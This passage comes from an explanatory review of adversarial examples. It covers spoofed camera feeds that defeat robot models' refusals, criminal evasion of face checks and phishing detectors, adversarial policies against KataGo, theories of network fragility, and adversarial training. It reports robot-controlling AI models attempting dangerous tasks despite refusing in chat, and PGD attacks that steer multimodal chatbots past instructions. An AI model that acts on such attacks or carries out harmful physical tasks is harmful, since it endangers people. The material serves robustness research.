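A person who saw only the falsified images would also think there was an apple under the knife, so they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. They show that a model's refusal depends on what it recognises, and whoever controls the camera feed can remove the reason to refuse. The blurred images are more worrying because most of the models carried on, whereas a person who could not make out what was under the knife would probably stop and check. A dirty lens might have a similar effect.

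Even with clear images, the models attempted more than a quarter of the dangerous tasks. This fits with *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), which tested several of the same models on a two-armed robot without manipulating the images and concluded that refusals in chat do not carry over to robot control. The RoboSpoof percentages are rates of attempts, as judged by another AI model, not accidents. Nobody checked where the objects ended up, the bottles were empty, and the electrical socket had no power.

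### What criminals do

Face checks are an obvious target for criminals because fooling one can bring in money directly. According to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, ID.me, a US company that verifies identities online, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. State agencies were using the checks to screen claims for unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The fraudsters wore masks, submitted deepfakes (synthetic images or videos of a face), or held up pictures and videos of other people. The company could count only the attempts it noticed, so its figure leaves out any that succeeded undetected. US prosecutors say a man in New Jersey did get fake driving licences past ID.me, with the help of several wigs, as part of a fraud worth 2.5 million dollars.

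The clearest record of criminals evading a classifier comes from phishing, in which a web page imitates a bank or another trusted company to collect passwords. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues studied a commercial phishing detector that examines the images on a page and passes cases it is unsure about to human analysts. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The attackers had cropped, blurred or partly masked the images, and there was no sign that they had used optimisation.

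These 100 cases don't give a success rate either. Pages that the detector confidently accepted never reached the analysts, so the cases would not include an optimised attack that worked perfectly. Still, the methods make sense for a phisher. Computing a gradient requires a copy of the model or a good substitute, and someone who knows how to use it. Blurring a logo takes seconds, and a phisher who fails with one page can put up another. The victim only has to recognise the logo, and people can do that even when it is blurred, cropped or half covered. Changes like these can far exceed the usual budget of 8 brightness steps.

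Real attackers often need no optimisation. Research on the worst possible small change to an input still helps show what a network depends on, but a company that wants to protect a product should first test it against simple tricks that don't require optimisation.

### Superhuman Go programs

These failures can persist even in systems that far outperform humans. Go programs have been much stronger than the best human players for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. The opponent learned by playing repeatedly against KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed, and it could change the board position only by making legal moves. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

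The opponent is weak enough that human amateurs can beat it. Its most successful method is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo apparently does not detect the threat to the ring until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and, playing online without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

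KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. One alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the version trained on the added positions, 81% against the nine-round version and 78% against the vision transformer. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

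KataGo was weak at defending a ring, even though Go should be an easy case for a defender. The rules determine who has won, so nobody needs a formula for what people would recognise, and a program can generate as many training games as its computing power allows. KataGo had also learned entirely by playing against opponents that were trying to beat it, but these were copies of itself with the same weakness, so ordinary self-play gave it little training in how to defend a ring.

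## Why do networks learn to depend on such small signals?

If a network has certain weights, many tiny changes to its input can add up to a wrong answer. This does not explain why training produces such weights, when people recognise the same pictures without relying on such faint signals. Researchers have looked for the cause in networks' components, the data, the training procedure, the way networks store what they learn, and the range of images they accept.

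### Parts that are easy to train

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed networks' fragility to the nearly linear parts that make them easy to train. A linear unit's output keeps growing as the input moves further in one direction, even where there were no training examples. The network can therefore assign high confidence to inputs unlike any it was trained on.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. The fast gradient sign method made it misclassify 55.4% of handwritten digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. The nearly linear network they attacked in the same way was 97.6% confident in its errors. However, the RBF network generalises poorly because its units recognise only close copies of a stored digit. The researchers tried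 deeper networks with similar units, but every one that was non-linear enough to resist the attack did badly even on its training data.

Linearity cannot be the whole explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that if a network were truly linear around each image, a single gradient would be enough to find the best attack, yet attacks that take many steps work much better. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also cites experiments as evidence against the theory, in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable.

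High dimension may not be essential either. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist whenever the boundary between classes lies close to the data, however many dimensions there are. Suppose two numbers, a and b, describe each image, with a = 1 for cats, a = −1 for dogs, and b = 0 for both. The score a + t·b then separates the classes perfectly for any t. The distance from a cat to the boundary is 1/√(1 + t²), which is 1 for t = 0 but only about 0.1 for t = 10. Both classifiers label every ordinary image correctly, but a change about a tenth as large is enough to fool the second. This leaves the question of why training produces a boundary so close to the data.

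### Useful patterns that people cannot see

One answer is that such a boundary can be more accurate. Training rewards a network only for correct answers, so the network comes to use any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if

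E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over images, and robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst permitted change to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

If the first average is 0.5 and the attacker can always shift the feature by 0.8, the second average is −0.3, so the feature helps on ordinary images but points to the wrong class under attack.

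Relying on faint signals can make a classifier more accurate. Suppose a visible signal averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint signal averages only 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it is more reliable. If both are normally distributed and independent, the most accurate rule weights each signal by its average divided by its variance, which gives the faint signal 40 times the weight of the visible one.

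| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy when the attacker can shift each signal by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible signal only | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Both signals, best weights | 98.7% | 7.6% |

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain faint signals of this kind, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random, say "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinarily trained classifier assigned it to that class, then stored it with that class as its label. To a person, the resulting collection looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. The network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

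In a stricter version, every picture in a class got the same wrong label, so all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A network that learned what people see in these pictures would call every dog in the test a cat and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones. The faint changes must therefore carry patterns that also occur in real photographs of the class named by the wrong label.

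A companion experiment removed the faint patterns instead. It used a network that had gone through adversarial training, meaning training on attacked images with their correct labels. For each training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated photograph until this robust network's last internal layer produced nearly the same output for both. A new network trained on the altered photographs, without any attacks, was accurate on ordinary images and also withstood many attacks. They then trained another network the same way on photographs altered using an ordinary network. It was accurate but had almost no robustness, so the difference came from the data.

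The paper drew several replies in 2019. In one, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Some errors are therefore specific to a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but answer that faint, useful patterns are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

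Gabriel Goh raised two other problems. First, the alterations might contain a little of what people can see in the new class, and Goh found that a network could get a little accuracy from this in the random-label version. This is unlikely to explain the fixed-label version, where the visible content consistently points to the wrong class. Second, Goh showed that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad. Adding a useless but easily shifted quantity to a visible one, such as how furry the animal looks, produces a feature that fits the definition but contains no hidden signal. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition is too broad, but reply that such features could not have taught the new networks to classify ordinary photographs.

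People may be able to see some of these patterns too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes a study in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

These experiments show that networks can learn from faint patterns, but they don't show that accuracy always depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

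### Fragile solutions where robust ones exist

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that training can miss a robust solution in this way. In their setting, the data form k clusters in d dimensions, just as photographs of cats and dogs might form one cluster per breed. Each cluster has one of two labels. The cluster centres all lie √d from the origin, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. The network has one hidden layer, whose units replace negative numbers with zero.

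A robust network for this task has one hidden unit per cluster, which switches on only near that cluster's centre. If d = 10,000 and k = 100, the centres are 100 from the origin, and for simplicity we can treat them as exactly at right angles to each other. To change the answer for an input at a centre, the attacker has to switch off that cluster's unit, which takes a change of length 50.

A linear classifier can also do the task, by adding up the evidence for all 100 clusters in a single weighted sum. For an input at a centre, only one cluster contributes, and the score is 1 or −1. But the attacker can move the input a distance of 1 along each of the 100 directions, always towards the wrong label. Each move changes the score by only 0.01, but together they bring it to zero. Because the directions are at right angles, the total change has a length of √100, or 10, instead of 50.

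Frei and colleagues proved that gradient descent, with steps so small that the weights move continuously, produces networks with the linear classifier's weakness. If each label belongs to a fair share of the clusters, a change of length on the order of √(d/k) alters the answer for almost every new input. Up to its sign, the same change works for all these inputs and for every network that training can converge to. This fits the universal changes and the transfer between networks that researchers have found in practice. Adding hidden units doesn't remove the weakness. The data don't cause it, because when the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate and withstands changes of order √d.

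The proof rests on an earlier result about what gradient descent prefers. After the network has classified all the training examples correctly, the loss keeps shrinking as the weights grow, and their proportions approach those of a solution to

minimise ‖θ‖² such that y · N(x) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ is the list of weights and N(x) is the network's output. Training thus leans towards small weights, which favour sharing. In the example, 100 separate units with no offset need a total squared weight about seven times as large as two shared units, one for each label. (The comparison is only a guide, because training may settle at a point that is not the true minimum.) The same preference helps the network generalise, and Frei and colleagues proved that too.

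Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that in a similar setting gradient descent moves each hidden unit's weights towards the sum of all the cluster centres with its label. The resulting network withstands only changes about √k times smaller than those a robust network could withstand. If the training labels instead identify each example's cluster, gradient descent learns a separate direction for each cluster, and the resulting two-class classifier is as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor. Finer labels alone do not guarantee this robustness. Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that classifies by cluster almost perfectly, although gradient descent does not produce it.

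They tested the idea on real images by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. One network learned only the two groups. Another learned all ten classes, and they combined its ten scores into two. The second network had higher robust accuracy as the attacks grew stronger, and the same was true for handwritten digits sorted into odd and even. But when Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network trained on all ten labels, its robust accuracy was 0% at a budget of 8/255. Ten labels may still be too coarse, since each class contains many kinds of picture, or averaging may be only part of the cause.

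Both proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and well-separated clusters. The proof by Li and colleagues also requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, but they saw the same averaging in an experiment with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

### More features than dimensions

The networks in these proofs share units even when they have plenty to spare. A real network may have to share them because it has more features to represent than units. Suppose one of its layers produces n numbers and represents each feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in n-dimensional space. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the layer can store more than n features if it lets their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because few features are present in any one image, so they seldom interfere with each other.

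If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, then the network's reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other features. For 100 directions in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is at least about 0.2 in size. Suppose every overlap is exactly 0.2 or −0.2. One other feature at full strength then shifts the reading of feature j by 0.2, which the network can suppress by ignoring weak readings. But an attacker can change all 99 other features by 0.05 each, raising those with positive overlap and lowering those with negative overlap. Each change adds 0.01 to the reading, and the total is 0.99, as if feature j were fully present. If the signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and typically leave about 0.1.

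Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using a toy model that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The model packs in more features when each one is rarer in the training data, so the researchers could control superposition by changing the data. They trained 30 models and attacked them with changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. In one pair of models they compared, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

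Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network, or even measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis used a proxy for it on ResNet18 photograph classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximately rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features at a time. With the same number of features, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust classifiers, as would happen if those classifiers had less superposition. But a layer whose output varied in fewer ways would also be easier to rebuild, so this evidence is weaker than the toy model's. They also found that a PGD attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage of a classifier from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack raised it only to 128.

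Gorton and Lewis also suggest, but did not test, a different explanation for the experiment with wrong labels. Attacked images might teach a new network something useful because the attack activates mixtures of genuine features that overlap with the target. The faint changes would then not contain a separate class of invisible patterns.

A cleaner test needs a task in which anyone can compute the right answer after every change. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built one in which each input value is evidence for one of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to pass all this evidence through a layer with m dimensions. With m = k, it gave each class a direction of its own, and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed at every budget tested. Any change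 large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and the overlaps predicted their form. The best change to the input is proportional to

Vᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where V is the matrix that turns the input into the m numbers, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions the network uses to read off the original class and the attacker's target. The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 would be a perfect match and random directions scored about 0.

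The same experiment suggests that attacks transfer because different networks learn similar arrangements of the classes. When the input values were independent of one another, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data made the networks learn almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

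Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer just before the output in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted well how an attack would disturb the scores of classes not involved in it (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. An attack therefore doesn't need classes to overlap in the final layer, although features may overlap in earlier layers. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but do not conclude that it is necessary.

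### Too many images count as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the image as, say, a cat with 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise to a person. They repeated this from many starting points and measured how many dimensions the resulting images vary in.

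One of their measures, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the images vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions of the data, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

The other measure compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In d dimensions, a fraction q⁻ᵈ of the images have a second distance more than q times the first. With q = 1.1, that fraction is 83% in 2 dimensions and 15% in 20, so we can estimate d from the observed ratios. When d is large, this method underestimates it unless it has an enormous number of samples, so its results for networks are lower limits.

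For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. Real photographs of a single class scored about 10 and 20 on the same two measures. The gap was larger for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. Images that fitted "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did images that fitted a string of random letters.

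The proposed explanation is that a set extending in nearly every direction passes close to every image, including photographs of dogs. Salvatore and colleagues support this with a calculation for a simple shape, an ellipsoid with d dimensions placed at random among D-dimensional images. The average squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term is the distance in directions the ellipsoid lacks, and it shrinks with every dimension added. For D = 3,072, the squared distance drops from about 500 for a shape with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them. This is a statement about ellipsoids, since nobody knows the true shape of a network's "cat" region. Even 50 is far more than an attacker needs, because changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3.

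The evidence from real networks is correlational. Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions by both measures, and random images lay further from those manifolds. The most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250. The ratio was lower for a few classes, and some of the images grown from noise for those classes were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

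Several things could produce this correlation without dimension being the cause of fragility. The search starts from noise, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If it stops after a short distance, the result is still mostly noise, so its measured dimension is close to the maximum. A short distance can therefore be a cause of high measured dimension as well as a result of it. The 90% threshold is also harder to reach for robust networks, whose confidence on ordinary test images is typically 60% to 70%. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, so a network can be fairly robust on average with almost no reduction in dimension for some classes. Training networks to have fewer dimensions would be a more direct test, but none of the 18 networks was trained that way.

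The comparison with people is less exact than it looks, because it compares every image a network accepts with photographs somebody took, rather than with every image people would accept. People would also accept a cat photograph with faint grain added, and grain can vary in all 3,072 directions. A strict count of dimensions would therefore reach its maximum for people too, although the participation ratio would barely change because grain adds little variance.

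### Where the explanations agree and conflict

All these accounts treat adversarial examples as a regular result of what networks learn. In several of them, the attacker lines up many small effects that would normally cancel or stay negligible, whether in a linear sum, an averaged unit or a crowded layer. In most, attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data come to rely on similar patterns, weights or overlaps. The accounts could all be partly right. For example, Stevinson and colleagues suggest that a faint but useful pattern might be fragile because the network stores it in a direction that overlaps with many others.

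These explanations disagree about what would make a network robust. If a lack of room forces features to overlap, a wider network should separate them and be harder to attack. In the setting Frei and colleagues study, width makes no difference, because gradient descent mixes the clusters however many units the network has. The explanations also disagree about whether robustness requires a trade-off. If faint patterns carry real information about the class, or if superposition lets a small network do the work of a larger one, a robust network should be less accurate or need more capacity. Li and colleagues predict no such trade-off on clustered data, where better labels are enough to make a network robust. Salvatore and colleagues predict that no remedy will fully succeed unless it shrinks the set of images that the network confidently accepts.

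Gorton and Lewis write that the field has reached no consensus on an explanation, as do Salvatore and colleagues. Stevinson and colleagues expect the cause to vary with the attack and the model, because an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

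## How much robustness does training on attacks buy?

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against evasion. It rewards a network for correct answers on attacked images, whereas ordinary training uses only unaltered ones. Developers can use it without knowing exactly why networks are fragile. On CIFAR-10 it raises robust accuracy from almost nothing to about 75%, but it lowers clean accuracy somewhat and requires much more computing power.

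### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where f_θ is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over images x with correct classes y. Goodfellow and colleagues already trained on one-step attacks in 2014. Mądry and colleagues put the problem in this form and used PGD to approximate the inner maximum. A typical training step on CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

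1. Take a batch of training images, say 1,024 of them.
2. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD, using the network's current weights and a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step the opposite way.

The last step treats the attacked images as fixed, although new weights would also change the worst attack. This is justified because, for a very small change in the weights, the worst-case loss changes at the same rate as the loss on the current worst image. But PGD finds only an approximately worst image, so the network learns to resist the attacks that PGD finds.

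The program also has to attack each image afresh every time it trains on it, because the updated network has different weak points. Suppose that running an image forward through the network takes one unit of computation. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about two, one for the layers' inputs and one for the weights, so an ordinary training step takes three. An attack step takes two because it doesn't need the gradient for the weights. Ten attack steps take 20 units, and training on the attacked image adds three. Many recipes also train on the unaltered image, which brings the total to 26, nearly nine times the computation of an ordinary step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a factor of nine for the usual ten-step attack.

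One such recipe, TRADES, minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where D measures how much the attack changes the network's class probabilities. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards stability, so a developer who raises β usually gets more robustness and less clean accuracy.

Training with a single attack step would save most of the extra computation, but it can fail suddenly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network still resists the one-step attack but loses its robustness to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed this way in about half of its runs. With a safeguard that monitors the training, none of the four runs failed, and average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.45%. That was slightly better than any earlier fast method, although a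 method with several attack steps still did better using several times as much computation.

Training for longer can also reduce robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the program first makes its weight changes smaller, and then falls considerably. Developers therefore keep the weights from the peak, or train on more images.

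### The standing on common benchmarks

Since 2020, RobustBench has kept a public leaderboard of robust networks. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one that needs no gradients. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all ordinary networks drop below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small network, ResNet-18, after standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. An additional module raised this to 47.3%. Under 20 steps of PGD, the same module appeared to add 9.5 points instead of 3, so the choice of attack matters a good deal when comparing defences.

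Most papers on robust networks don't report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected these accuracies for all 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench rankings. The table shows the most robust network in each ranking, followed by the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 assumes brightness values from 0 to 1.

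| Dataset and budget | Networks | Best network: clean | Best network: robust | Average loss against the best ordinary network | Average loss against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

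The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 0.5% of unaltered photographs. The most robust one misclassifies 6.4%, about 13 times as many, and still fails on a quarter of the photographs under attack.

Part of that difference comes from the choice of architecture, so the last column is a fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training. It covers the 90 networks for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for the exact same architecture. For another 94, he substituted a related architecture, and including these changes the four averages to 7.6, 3.5, 17.5 and 8.5 points. The CIFAR-100 average of 17.5 is probably too high. Bunzel appears to compare the best CIFAR-100 network with a substitute's accuracy of 95.34%, the figure he gives for that substitute on CIFAR-10, a much easier task.

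Even the exact matches combine results from different training recipes, and some of the robust networks had additional training data. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) offers a more controlled comparison on ImageNet. Its three transformers reached clean accuracies of 80.4% to 82.7% with ordinary training, and adversarial training lowered these by about 10 percentage points.

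The 75.3% record on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. It belongs to MeanSparse, a method that takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal signals. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on the RobustBench leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of 73.7%. RobustBench looks for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, and accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Such an attack would explain the ranking if it had brought MeanSparse below 73.7%. Either way, the newest network in Bunzel's collection dates from 2024, and much of the later work on CIFAR-10 has aimed to improve networks that are smaller or need less computation.

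Some published ImageNet results are higher than the leaderboard figures in the table. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% with a transformer of about a billion weights and more than a billion images from the web. They limited the computation by training mostly on small images with a two-step attack, and used larger images and three-step attacks only in the much shorter final stages. They report a clean accuracy of 83.9% alongside the released weights. This is above the median for the ordinary networks in Bunzel's collection (82.6%) but well below the best (91.0%). *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, from 2025, raised the robust accuracy only slightly, to 71.54%.

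### Would more computing power be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this kind of scaling could go on CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a common photograph classifier, with between 6 million and 316 million weights. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million artificial photographs from image generators of varying quality. The researchers then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

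L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows, but E remains however large both become. Worse artificial images raise B and E. The other constants come from the fit, which also predicted the loss for image generators that the researchers had left out of it.

According to the formula, developers should enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate. The previous record-holding network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored almost a point higher. A larger training run produced the 73.7% network.

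With further scaling, robust accuracy is forecast to level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. The 73.7% network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so this would be several hundred million times as many.

The extrapolation can't be precise, because the largest runs used for the fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations by the paper's formula for compute, nearly ten orders of magnitude below the target. They also used only one type of network and one training recipe, and a better recipe could change both the slope and the limit. The estimate is strong evidence that simply enlarging the 2024 method is impractical, but we can infer little from it about what another method might achieve.

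The test itself may account for part of the limit. An attack is supposed to leave the picture recognisable, but CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that a change of 8 brightness steps can make a blurry horse look like a deer. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had got wrong, and correctly labelled about 64% of them on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, almost exactly where the formula levels off.

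By a stricter count, 727 of the images no longer showed a recognisable member of their class. For 39% of those, most human judges chose the same wrong class as the network. Without these 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for humans to 96.5%.

The match at 90% could be a coincidence, since the study had only three human judges, all from the research team. The 90.5% figure also isn't people's robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network and nobody could compute the worst image for a human judge. Still, some of the remaining errors clearly shouldn't count against the network. Attacks during training can create invalid images too, and training then teaches the network, for example, to label an image "horse" when it now looks like a deer.

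*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that training provably robust networks for longer on a fixed set of images brings diminishing gains. The ImageNet results show that more images and larger networks also help on a harder task. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that larger ordinary networks also resist some changes better, with attack success rates falling by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But those tests used random changes, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than worst-case attacks.

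Defenders can also use the computing power when the model answers. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a follow-up from Bartoldson's group, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested this on chatbots that can read images. They instructed three models to ignore any text in a picture, then used PGD to push each model towards a reply of the attacker's choice. The higher the attacker's loss, the further the attack is from success. After 300 steps, the instruction had raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with the most adversarial training, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for one with less. For the model with none, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Extra computation at this stage therefore seems to add to the protection from adversarial training without replacing it.

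### Is the loss of accuracy necessary?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Suppose each image has one strong signal, which is 1 or −1 and indicates the correct class 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 faint signals, each of which averages 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. One faint signal barely helps to tell cats from dogs, but the sign of their sum gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

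An attacker who can shift every signal by 0.06 can make a cat's faint signals look exactly like a dog's. A classifier that sums the faint signals is then wrong 99.9% of the time. One that uses only the strong signal keeps its 95% accuracy, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

The earlier example with visible and faint signals compared two particular rules, but this result covers every possible classifier. Take one with 99% clean accuracy. The strong signal is misleading in 5% of images, and the classifier can be wrong about at most a fifth of those, or its total error would exceed 1%. Now the attacker takes a cat with a correct strong signal and reverses its faint signals. The result is statistically identical to an unaltered dog with a misleading strong signal, and the classifier says "dog" for at least four fifths of such images. In general, if the strong signal is right with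 probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p),

which is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%, in this case. A classifier with almost no clean error has almost no robust accuracy.

The proof depends on the two classes overlapping once the attacker has moved them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this on real photographs. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes are about 54 brightness steps apart in ℓ∞ distance, so an attacker with a budget of 8 steps cannot move either of them even halfway to the other. Yang and colleagues proved that whenever classes are this well separated, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust within the budget, and they concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods. In their experiments, robust networks generalised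 poorly from training to test images, and randomly switching off some units during training helped.

Their measurement rules out the simplest version of the overlap, but such a classifier could exist without anyone being able to find it. Giving each image the label of its nearest training photograph, for example, would be robust on the training images, but it labels fewer than half of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Learning a robust classifier that generalises may also require far more data than learning an ordinary one.

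The photographs in a dataset are also only a sample of the images people would assign to each class. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that the full classes do come within 8 steps of each other in places. For about 280 of the 10,000 test images (39% of 727), most judges put an altered version within the budget in the same wrong class as the network did. No classifier can keep the original label for every version of these images within the budget and also always agree with people. But these images make up less than 3% of the test set, so they cannot account for most of the quarter that the best network gets wrong.

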